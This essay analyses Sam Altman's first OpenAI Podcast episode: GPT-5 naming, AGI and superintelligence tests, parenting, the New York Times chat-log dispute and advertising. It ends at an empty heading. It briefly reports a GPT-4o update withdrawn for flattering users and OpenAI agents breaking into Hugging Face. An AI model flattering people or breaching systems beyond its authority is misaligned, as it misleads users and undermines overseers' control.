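# Sam Altman on the first episode of The OpenAI Podcast (June 2025)

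## The episode and its setting

*The OpenAI Podcast* is an interview show that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, makes about its own work. In the first episode, released on 18 June 2025, host Andrew Mayne talks for about 40 minutes with Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive. They discuss GPT-5 (the model the company was about to release), how capable AI might become, using a chatbot while raising a baby, advertising, and the data centers OpenAI wanted to build. Several of Altman's remarks made headlines. Most of them concerned things that were about to happen, so readers can now check them.

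OpenAI released a one-minute trailer on 13 June and the full conversation five days later. It was available on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube, according to TechRadar's *‘My kids will never be smarter than AI’*. The catalogue My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast OpenAI Podcast* lists the running time as 40:23. It lists exactly the same length for episode 5, so one of the two figures may be wrong. But the last chapter of episode 1 starts at 38:45, so the episode runs about 40 minutes in either case.

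The running order below follows the show notes to OpenAI's *Sam Altman on AGI, GPT-5, and what's next*. Each chapter's length is the difference between its time mark and the next.

| Starts at | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Welcome | 1:00 |
| 1:00 | Parenthood | 3:10 |
| 4:10 | AGI, superintelligence and science | 3:00 |
| 7:10 | Operator and Deep Research | 3:20 |
| 10:30 | GPT-5 and the naming of models | 3:10 |
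| 13:40 | Privacy and the *New York Times* lawsuit | 2:35 |
| 16:15 | Advertising in ChatGPT | 4:15 |
| 20:30 | Social media and user behavior | 2:55 |
| 23:25 | Stargate and compute | 8:05 |
| 31:30 | Future progress and new devices | 7:15 |
| 38:45 | Final thoughts | 1:38 |

In early 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser on someone's behalf, and Deep Research, which searched the web and wrote up what it found. Stargate, which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025, is a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers in the United States.

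Headlines about the episode may mislead readers about how it divides its time. Data centers and devices together take up more than 15 minutes, well over a third of the episode. Parenthood, the subject of TechRadar's piece, takes up about three minutes. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, has no chapter of his own.

### AGI and compute

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system would qualify if it did most paid jobs better than people do, largely without supervision, whether or not it understood or felt anything. The charter doesn't include a test for this, or say who decides when a system qualifies or whether plumbing counts as well as programming. This vagueness had practical consequences in 2025 because, under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft,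 its largest backer, Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI. Altman therefore had a practical as well as a philosophical interest in how people used the term.

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Training a model is a large expense that comes mostly before release. Running it costs money every time a user sends a message, so that expense grows with use. In March 2025, ChatGPT's new image generator became so popular that Altman posted "our GPUs are melting," referring to these chips, and OpenAI temporarily limited how many images people could make.

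The advertising and Stargate chapters are more closely related than they seem, because a free product with a huge audience needs a lot of compute, and somebody has to pay for it.

### A company interviewing its own chief executive

OpenAI describes the show as a look at AI "told by the people closest to the work." The description is fair, and the speakers' closeness to the work is the main thing to keep in mind when using the episode as evidence.

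OpenAI introduced Mayne to an audience in 2023 as its science communicator, a bestselling novelist and a television performer who had once swum with great white sharks in a stealth suit he designed. By his account, he joined the company as an engineer on the Applied team and became science communicator later. His speaking page, *Andrew Mayne, AI Keynote Speaker*, also calls him OpenAI's first prompt engineer, meaning someone who works out how to word instructions so that a language model follows them as intended.

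He had left OpenAI's staff by the time he hosted the episode, but he remained close to the company. He founded Interdimensional, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI, and the speaking page lists OpenAI, without a date, among the companies whose teams he has helped. In April 2026, StrictlyVC's *Anthropic’s revenue surges while OpenAI debates the timing of its IPO* carried a report that he was a founding partner of Zero Shot, a venture fund with a $100 million target, with two other people from OpenAI. He therefore had personal and probably commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company whose chief executive he was questioning, though this doesn't make him a dishonest interviewer.

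The interview is mostly useful as a record of what Altman was willing to say in public on a known date. For this purpose it is arguably better evidence than a newspaper interview. He was speaking to a friendly host on his own company's channel, and OpenAI chose to publish the recording, so it would be hard for him to claim later that a hostile reporter had quoted him selectively. The episode comes close to settling what position OpenAI's chief executive took on advertising in June 2025.

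The episode is much weaker evidence of whether Altman's position was sound or complete. It spends two and a half minutes on privacy and the lawsuit *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. Altman is answering a former OpenAI employee, and no one from the newspaper is there to dispute his account of the case. He could also have described his feelings about advertisements sincerely even if colleagues were already sketching an ad product, and the interview would not have revealed their work.

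The episode covers subjects that are awkward for OpenAI, including a lawsuit and advertising. Its weakness is more likely to lie in how questions are put and whether anyone presses the answer. TechRadar called the question that opened the parenting discussion "softball." For comparison, the technology analyst Ben Thompson interviewed Altman in March 2025 for Stratechery, which is hardly hostile to OpenAI but isn't owned by it. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Thompson asked whether OpenAI should have an advertising product, whether becoming a consumer company had made its relationship with Microsoft untenable, and whether its retreat from openness had been unnecessary and perhaps even bad for business. The question about openness includes a case against the company, so readers can judge Altman's reply by how well it meets that case.

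OpenAI (2026) made much the same point when it later bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show. It promised that the hosts would keep choosing their own guests and making their own editorial decisions, and called this independence "foundational to their credibility." TBPN nonetheless sits within OpenAI's strategy department. OpenAI makes no comparable promise in its description of its own podcast.

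The show notes give chapter titles but no transcript, so most people who read about the episode saw only the few striking sentences that reporters quoted. Reporters may have left out hedges that Altman added soon afterwards. Where the exact wording matters, it helps to have two reports that agree on it.

### OpenAI in June 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and became widely known after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. At the end of March 2025, it reported 500 million weekly users and, on the same day, announced a funding round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The Japanese investor SoftBank led the round but could cut its contribution sharply if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company by the end of the year.

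Revenue was growing quickly too. In June the company said it had reached an annual rate of about $10 billion, after losing roughly $5 billion in 2024. Most of the revenue came from subscriptions, and in late 2024 the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said paying consumers provided about three quarters of it. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month and Pro cost $200, and businesses had separate plans.

But most users paid nothing. *The Information* reported about 20 million paying subscribers in the spring of 2025, or around 4% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. Each of the other 96% used some of OpenAI's compute and brought in no subscription money. OpenAI had only a few ways to deal with that: persuade more of them to pay, make the models cheaper to run, keep raising capital, or show them advertisements. Altman said at the time that he hoped more of them would pay. In May he had talked about making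 ChatGPT people's main AI subscription, which gave Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* its title. The venture firm's summary of that talk also describes college students using ChatGPT almost as an operating system, people in their twenties and thirties treating it as a life advisor, and older users mostly searching with it. If those patterns held, a growing number of people would be telling ChatGPT a great deal about themselves, which makes the episode's questions about privacy and advertising more pointed than they would be for a search engine.

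The product itself was a muddle, at least in its names. A paying user who opened ChatGPT's menu in June 2025 had to choose among models that included:

- GPT-4o, the everyday default, which handled text, images and sound. The "o" stood for "omni."
- o3, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. It was slower and much better at hard questions.
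- o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model.
- GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released in that order.

OpenAI's 4o and o4 models belonged to different families, o3 was generally stronger than o4-mini, and 4.1 was newer than 4.5. There was no o2, apparently to avoid a clash with the telephone company of that name. Someone who picked the highest number would often have picked the wrong model. This is why part of the conversation about GPT-5 was about naming.

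### Altman's other appearances that month

Altman gave many interviews in June 2025, and it is easy to credit a remark to the wrong one. The OpenAI episode is most likely to be confused with his appearance on *Uncapped*, a podcast hosted by his brother Jack Altman, a venture investor. That conversation came out on 17 June, a day before OpenAI's. In it, Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim that was widely reported the same week as his remarks to Mayne. The two are also easy to confuse because both were friendly conversations with a host who had a personal connection to him.

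He also spoke at AI Startup School, an event for young founders run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Metacast's *Sam Altman* (2025) lists the recording as published on 21 June and covering the founding of OpenAI, AI companions, new interfaces, robotics and the difficulty of scaling up infrastructure. Some of these subjects also come up in the last third of the OpenAI episode. On 24 June, two journalists from *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, interviewed him on stage, and he argued with them about their employer's lawsuit against OpenAI.

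VnExpress' *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his kids will 'never be smarter than AI'* reports the parenting remark from June alongside comments on the same theme that Altman made in January on another podcast, *Re:Thinking*. VnExpress labels the January comments properly, but the two are so similar that a reader, or another outlet rewriting the story, could easily mistake them for one statement.

### What the show became

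New episodes came out about twice a month at first, then less regularly. By mid-June 2026, the *OpenAI Podcast* page on Play Podcasts listed 22 entries, apparently including the trailer, with about 15 hours of audio. OpenAI's own page later listed episode 22, on motor racing.

The notes to the first 22 episodes list Altman as a guest only once more, in October 2025, when he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined two Broadcom executives to announce a chip partnership. Otherwise Mayne mostly interviewed OpenAI's researchers and product managers. Guests from outside the company were mostly partners, customers or students who used ChatGPT, and one, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, was an investor in OpenAI.

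Some later episodes returned to questions from the first. In February 2026 Asad Awan, who worked on advertising at OpenAI, explained why the company was testing ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's notes for the episode include a chapter on skepticism about the idea. In June 2026 three researchers discussed how an OpenAI model had helped to disprove an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mayne and Altman had spent three minutes of the first episode on AGI, superintelligence and science, at a time when such discoveries were still mostly a forecast.

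## GPT-5 and the meaning of superintelligence

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by June 2025 people had been asking about its successor for more than two years. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman published a plan in February 2025 to release GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5, which would unify OpenAI's models and remove the "hated" menu where users had to pick one. In April he changed the plan, saying that OpenAI would release o3 separately after all and that GPT-5 would follow in a few months.

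So Altman had reason to be careful when Mayne asked when GPT-5 would come out. He answered, "Probably sometime this summer," and added, "I don't know exactly when."

### How the press reported the forecast

The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"* reported both halves of his answer and called him "noticeably noncommittal." TweakTown's *Sam Altman says next-gen GPT-5 is coming this summer* was less careful. Its summary said Altman had announced a summer launch, although the line under the headline kept both of his hedges. Adweek also treated the remark as an announcement. Harvey (2025), in eWeek's *Sam Altman Just Revealed OpenAI’s Roadmap*, presented it as part of a plan but kept the "probably." Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has started a new podcast* said there was still no launch date.

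MSPoweruser's *Sam Altman Talks GPT-5, AGI, and AI Privacy* differs from the other coverage. It says Altman gave no deadline, which is strictly true, but it omits the summer timeframe and quotes him as saying, "We won't ship it until it's ready." That sentence doesn't appear in the accounts of the same exchange by The Decoder, TweakTown, Harvey and Tom's Guide. They may have left it out, or MSPoweruser may have turned a paraphrase into a quotation, so it isn't safe to attribute the sentence to Altman without a transcript to confirm it. The difference matters because the sentence makes readiness the condition for release, while the rest of the exchange suggests that OpenAI had a lot of freedom over what to call GPT-5.

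The forecast itself was right. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, fifty days after the episode.

### What the number meant

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict huge amounts of text, which takes months and a lot of compute. In post-training, developers adjust the network with examples, ratings and practice problems so that it follows instructions and reasons better. Altman told Mayne that the numbering "used to be much clearer," since GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each came from a new and larger pretraining run, and a new number meant a new model.

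By 2025 OpenAI could keep improving a model long after its pretraining had ended. It had updated GPT-4o repeatedly without renaming it. These updates included one in April 2025 that OpenAI withdrew within days because it made the model too flattering. Altman said the company was debating whether to "turn up the big number on new models" or keep updating models under the same name.

Mayne then asked whether he would be able to tell GPT-5 from a really good GPT-4.5. Altman answered, "Not necessarily." He said OpenAI could keep updating GPT-4.5, "or at some point you could call it five."

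Reporters paid less attention to this than to the summer date, but it affects how informative the date was. If OpenAI could decide which model to call GPT-5, Altman was partly predicting his own company's choice of name, and a company can usually meet that kind of date. In December 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* had described a troubled OpenAI project, code-named Orion, as the future GPT-5, but two months later Altman said Orion would be released as GPT-4.5. How OpenAI trained a model no longer determined its name, though calling a weak model GPT-5 would have embarrassed the company. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 had.

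A business that builds a product on a model wants to know when the model changes, because the same request may start to produce different results. According to BriefRead's chapter summary of the episode, Altman weighed keeping the name GPT-5 through later updates against numbering them 5.1, 5.2 and so on. Harvey quotes him calling the existing choice of models a "whole mess" and reports that he wanted to return to a plain sequence of GPT-5, then GPT-6.

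### What OpenAI released in August

The Decoder had wondered in June whether GPT-5 would be a new model, a router or some combination. In ChatGPT, it was a combination of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them for each message. The router's choice depended on the kind of conversation, the difficulty of the request, the tools it needed and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this."

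There was a good case for this design, because few people had ever opened the menu to choose a reasoning model. A few days after the launch, Altman reported that the share of free users who used reasoning on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Many of them were getting better answers to hard questions without knowing that they previously had to choose a reasoning model to get them.

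The launch went badly anyway. The router failed for part of the first day, and Altman said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o and the other older models from the menu with almost no warning. Tangermann's *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6* describes a model that felt like an iterative improvement and whose colder tone upset people who had grown attached to its predecessor. Within about a day OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users, and it soon brought back the menu as well. *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5*, an account of a dinner Altman held for reporters a week after the launch, puts GPT-5 roughly level with Google's and Anthropic's models, whereas GPT-4 had been far ahead of its rivals.

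"I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," Altman said, as Platformer reported. OpenAI had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome an upgrade, and had not considered that some users had a parasocial, or one-sided, attachment to GPT-4o. He thought they were "a very small percentage" of users, but that could still be a lot of people. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by then, and 0.1% of that is 700,000.

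Many users could answer Mayne's question by telling GPT-5 from earlier models, though hardly in the way either man had in mind. They recognized it by its manner, and many of them preferred the old one. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said OpenAI had better models that it lacked the capacity to offer, so GPT-5 was the best model the company could serve to everyone rather than the best it had.

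OpenAI has since numbered its updates. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and OpenAI's notes to a podcast episode about it describe an attempt to combine "IQ and EQ," which reads like a reply to the complaints about tone. GPT-5.2 followed in December. Product Hunt lists GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by November. A higher number now reliably means a newer model, which wasn't true in June 2025. Other parts of the simplification did not last. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had switched off automatic routing for most users who didn't pay, and users again have model names to learn, because GPT-6.2 comes in two versions, Astra and Sol.

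### Whether AI had already passed AGI

Altman similarly said that AGI no longer had a fixed definition. He told Mayne that the definition many people would have given five years earlier had been "well surpassed." He expected more people every year to conclude that AGI had arrived. But The Decoder reported that he disagreed with those who thought it already had, even with o3 available.

The claim is hard to check because Altman didn't say whose definition he meant. Someone asked in 2020 might well have given a loose definition, such as a program that could talk about anything, write working software and pass professional exams, and the models of 2025 did all of that. But OpenAI's own definition, from 2018, requires doing most paid jobs better than people, and no model in June 2025 came near to that. The company's contract with Microsoft reportedly used another measure, profit, which an accountant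 can check.

He had said much the same in an earlier talk at the Technical University of Munich. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* connects that talk with the "AI effect," which the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up as "AI is anything that has not been done yet." Altman complained that people now saw "a nice little chatbot." His complaint is partly fair, but people also revise their definitions for good reasons. Many once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997 but could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor test of general intelligence.

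Altman's position on AGI changed within six months. He began by denying that it was here. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term," in an interview reprinted in Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI …* (2025). By December, Windows Central reported, he was suggesting that AGI might already have "whooshed by" without much notice.

### His test for superintelligence

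Because AGI is so hard to define, Altman offered Mayne a test for the next stage. He would call a system superintelligent if it could make new scientific discoveries independently or significantly enhance human research. This is The Decoder's paraphrase, and Altman may have meant something closer to "greatly" than "significantly." He added that no system had done it yet.

Altman's definition is narrow by the standards of the field. *Superintelligence*, an AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 description of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field," including wisdom and social skills. Altman's test requires only one ability, so a system could pass it and still be very bad at others, such as negotiation.

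Altman's definition also has two parts joined by "or," and a system needs to satisfy only one. BriefRead's summary mentions autonomous discovery but leaves out helping human researchers. The omission matters because that part is much easier to satisfy. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced about 200 million predicted structures, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. On any ordinary reading, it significantly enhanced human research. Yet hardly anyone calls it superintelligent, and Altman presumably didn't mean to, so it is unclear how much help is enough to meet the definition.

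OpenAI later suggested a figure, though not as a definition. On an episode of OpenAI's podcast from November 2025, OpenAI's *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025), Kevin Weil, its head of science, said he wanted to help scientists do the next 25 years of research in five. That is a fivefold speed-up of research as a whole, which is a much harder target than a fivefold speed-up of one step. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

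1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If data analysis takes 30% of a project and a new tool makes it instantaneous, the project goes about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). To make the project five times as fast, even an instantaneous tool has to take over at least 80% of the work.

A fivefold threshold would therefore exclude a DNA sequencer, and probably AlphaFold too, since each speeds up only some of the steps in a biologist's work. But the threshold is so high that the two parts of the test become nearly the same, because an AI that does four fifths of the research is doing much of the discovering. Speed is also an imperfect measure. Galileo couldn't have found Jupiter's moons without a telescope, so in that sense it helped him more than any speed-up could, but he had to work out for himself that the points of light were moons. If the test is to exclude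 telescopes, "greatly" has to mean that the AI supplies a large part of the reasoning, not just that it has a large effect.

### The discoveries of 2026

*Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Altman wrote in a blog post the week before the episode that humanity had "passed the event horizon" at which AI begins to improve itself. In the same post, he predicted that systems able to produce novel insights would probably arrive in 2026. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), he said he saw only a "glimmer of AI doing new science" in GPT-5 and thought GPT-6 might really do it.

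The first big result, in May 2026, disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 such pairs. A well-chosen square grid gives more, though the count still grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than these grids. An internal OpenAI model found the disproof, and nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Mayne's guests discussed the result on the podcast that June.

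In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three of the variables. Trying every setting of *n* variables takes about 2^*n* steps. Better methods had reduced the base to around 1.3, but each added variable still multiplied the time by a fixed factor. The hypothesis was that some such factor above one is unavoidable. The new algorithm runs in 2^*o*(*n*) steps, so the average factor per variable shrinks toward one as the puzzles grow. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) says a computer-checked proof came with it. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and said that one of its models had found the core algorithm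 with no human input.

If mathematics counts as science, these results pass Altman's test for autonomous discovery. They are new and correct, and experts had cared about the questions for decades. People chose the questions, which limits how autonomous the work was, because choosing a good question is a large part of research. But a doctoral student who settled one of Erdős's conjectures would be credited with a discovery even though Erdős had picked the problem.

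It is less clear whether mathematics counts. According to BriefRead's summary, Altman cared about science because it improves people's lives, and his example was better treatments for disease. A theorem about points in the plane doesn't treat any disease. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a biologist may wait months for experimental results that are then open to dispute. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. However, OpenAI's description of the Weil episode lists mathematics with physics and biology as fields of scientific progress. The company can hardly count mathematics as science when describing its ambitions but exclude it when someone applies the test. By the plain wording of the test, AI had passed by October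 2026 at the latest.

Few people concluded from this that superintelligence had arrived, which suggests that the test was too easy.

### Stricter tests

Altman himself seems to have wanted a harder test well before these results. In August 2025, on Huge Conversations' *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), he described a system that would do better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and run the company better than he could. Proving one theorem, even a famous one, doesn't show that a system can do this, because a research team also has to decide which experiments deserve scarce compute and when to give up on an idea.

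The next month he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that in "another couple of years" AI could plausibly make discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own," as Fortune (2025) reported, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. That standard requires more than a discovery humans have not yet made. Mathematicians had failed to settle Erdős's conjecture for 80 years, but this doesn't prove that they could not settle it. With the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers posted simpler proofs within days of seeing the first one, so humans could reach the ideas once they had been shown an approach.

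In December 2025, on the same podcast where he said AGI might have whooshed by, Altman went further and defined superintelligence as a system better than any person at being president, running a major company or leading a large scientific laboratory, even if that person had AI to help. Under this definition, helping human researchers no longer counts. If a scientist working with AI still does better than the AI alone, the AI isn't superintelligent yet.

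Altman had offered all three of these alternatives before AI produced the results that passed the original test, so the dates don't support the usual version of the charge that he moved the goalposts. The alternatives also don't get steadily harder, since September's test is arguably easier than August's. He seems to have been trying out definitions in conversation, and it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as OpenAI's official position.

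OpenAI's public statements in 2026 mostly placed superintelligence in the future. In April, the company held a forum on its new superintelligence blueprint, where Altman and two colleagues discussed how society should prepare for extremely capable models. But in July, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Altman said that the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an expert told the magazine that the breach didn't prove the singularity had arrived.

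On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise the limits only as safeguards improve. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This implies that nobody has built it yet, but by the definition Altman gave Mayne, OpenAI had done so a month before the proposal.

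The proposal also suggests using perplexity, a different yardstick that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of ten means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely words. Companies can calculate perplexity for every model they train, and it falls gradually, so they could use it to define a limit. Discoveries, by contrast, come irregularly, and people argue for years about how much each one matters. But no one can tell from a perplexity score alone whether a model will discover something or could run a laboratory.

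## Trust in ChatGPT: parenting, privacy and advertising

Altman expected AI to overtake people in general, and he told Mayne, "My kids will never be smarter than AI." Several outlets put that line in their headlines.

Altman became a father in February 2025. In his son's first weeks he used ChatGPT "constantly," and by June he was mostly asking it about developmental stages. People had clearly looked after babies without ChatGPT, he said, but "I don't know how I would've done that." He expected his children to grow up "vastly more capable" than his own generation and not to mind that AI was smarter than they were. He also expected people to form "somewhat problematic" or worse parasocial relationships with AI, and said "society will have to figure out new guardrails."

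### How the press reported the parenting remarks

TechCrunch's coverage was fairly gentle. Silberling (2025), in *‘Kid-pilled’ Sam Altman ‘constantly’ asked ChatGPT questions about his newborn*, compared Altman's habit with the frantic googling parents have done for decades. She worried about chatbots giving false answers, but pointed out that parenting groups on Facebook are risky too. She was more concerned about very young children using ChatGPT themselves.

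PC Gamer's *OpenAI supremo Sam Altman says he 'doesn't know how' he would have* mocked Altman for apparently not thinking of books, friends or family, and complained that he gave no sense of AI's limits. That complaint is unfair to the episode, because PC Gamer left out his warning about parasocial relationships, and NDTV reported that elsewhere in the conversation he said it was interesting that people trusted ChatGPT so much, given that AI "hallucinates," or makes things up. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he said.

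This advice conflicts somewhat with asking ChatGPT about a newborn all day. A parent can do both by checking the answers that matter, though an exhausted parent at three in the morning is probably not checking much. A wrong answer about when babies start to smile does little harm, but one about a fever in a month-old baby, who needs a doctor promptly, could do a great deal.

PC Gamer had a better point about capability. If AI writes everything for children from the start, many of them may never learn to write well. Altman could still be right that children will get more done with AI than their parents did, even if they are worse than their parents at the same tasks without it.

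Fortune reported both Altman's optimism and his warning. Freedman (2025), in *OpenAI CEO says his kids will ‘never be smarter than AI’*, also cited Ying Xu, who studies education at Harvard. Xu thinks an AI companion that asks children questions can improve their comprehension and vocabulary, but that AI could also hinder their language and social development because it can't fully recreate conversation with people. Freedman also mentioned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after falling in love with a chatbot. The chatbot was made by Character.AI, not OpenAI. Freedman dated the boy's death to 2025, but he died in February 2024.

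TechRadar objected to Altman's confidence that society would deal with the downsides, and thought he was disclaiming responsibility for a problem OpenAI was creating. Altman is hard to defend here, because OpenAI decides who may use ChatGPT and how it talks to them, so it could build many of the guardrails itself.

The "never smarter" line echoed a remark Altman made on *Re:Thinking* in January, before his son's birth, as Dyos reported in *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter* (2025). "Who really cares?" he asked then. He thought working out which questions to ask would come to matter more than working out the answers.

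### Protections for children

Mayne told a story about a father who was tired of discussing Thomas the Tank Engine, so he had his child talk to ChatGPT's voice mode instead. An hour later the child was still talking to it. Altman replied, "Kids love voice mode." TechRadar pointed out that OpenAI's own guidelines say ChatGPT isn't meant for children under 13, and that a child who wants to talk about Thomas is probably younger than that. Silberling added that ChatGPT had no vetted parental controls.

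In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their son, who was 16, had killed himself that April after long conversations with ChatGPT. A month after the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off voice mode. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and applying stricter settings to anyone who seems to be under 18. The parental controls are for teenagers aged 13 and over, so they don't apply to a small child talking to ChatGPT on a parent's account.

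Altman had predicted that society would have to work out guardrails, and some states are now trying to do so in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

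### The dispute over chat logs

*The New York Times* accuses OpenAI of training on its articles and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. To prove the reproduction, it wanted to see ChatGPT's past answers, and it argued that users who got around its paywall might delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would normally have deleted. The order also covered supposedly temporary chats, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted with alarm.

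Altman told Mayne that the newspaper's request was a "crazy overreach." According to Webull, he said OpenAI would fight it and added, "I do think we will win." He hoped the dispute would make society realize that privacy matters.

Webull also wrote, misleadingly, that OpenAI generally keeps user data for 30 days. ChatGPT keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then has 30 days to remove it from its systems. In *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), explained that the order overrode this deletion for free users, most paying consumers and many developers. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI stored the data separately, and only a small legal and security team could see it.

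The order required OpenAI to keep the chats but didn't give the newspaper access to them. Keeping them still broke a promise to users who had deleted their chats.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides jointly asked the judge to lift it. OpenAI still had to keep some chats from April to September of that year. Altman got most of what he wanted on retention, though through this agreement rather than by winning his appeal.

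The New York Times also demanded 20 million conversations, chosen at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), saying the newspaper had first asked for 1.4 billion and had rejected alternatives, such as searching the sample for chats that might contain its articles. But OpenAI had itself proposed a sample of 20 million earlier in the case, when the newspaper wanted 120 million. The magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the sample, and a district judge upheld her order in January 2026.

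The privacy risk was smaller than OpenAI's blog post suggested because the company would first remove identifying details and only the newspaper's lawyers and consultants would see the chats. Some risk remained, since people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, employers and marriages, and a chat can identify someone without containing a name.

### What Altman said about advertising

Altman told Mayne that OpenAI had no advertising product yet but that he was "not totally against it." He liked the ads on Instagram and had bought things from them. Barchart and Kumar (2025), in *ChatGPT ads could be coming soon says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, both quote him as saying it would be a "trust-destroying moment" if OpenAI changed the model output "in exchange for who is paying us more." He said any ad would have to be useful and clearly separate from the output, and that the burden of proof would be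 very high.

This leaves a lot of room for making money. Suppose a traveler asks ChatGPT for a quiet hotel in Lisbon, and Hotel A suits her better than Hotel B. There are at least three ways for OpenAI to earn something:

- **An ad beside the answer.** ChatGPT recommends A, and a labeled box below the answer advertises B, which paid for the space.
- **A commission on the purchase.** ChatGPT recommends A, the traveler books it through ChatGPT, and A pays OpenAI a share of the price.
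- **Payment that alters the answer.** B pays OpenAI, and ChatGPT recommends B.

Altman ruled out only payment that alters the answer. In October 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are coming*, he said that taking money to put a worse hotel above a better one would be "probably catastrophic" for a user's relationship with ChatGPT. He said a commission was probably fine if OpenAI took the same cut from every hotel and no payment influenced the recommendation.

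Taking the same percentage from every hotel would still give OpenAI a reason to favor expensive ones. In March 2025, Altman floated a fee of about 2%. At that rate, OpenAI would earn $2 a night from a $100 hotel and $6 from a $300 one. A flat fee per booking would fix that, but OpenAI would still earn nothing if ChatGPT told the traveler to stay with family.

The headlines oversimplified Altman's position. Adweek presented him as open to ads, while The Decoder described him as skeptical and said there were no current plans for them. Both were fair, since he was open to some ads and strongly against others. The headline on Kumar's article said "coming soon," but the article itself said there was no timeline.

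### From "last resort" to launch

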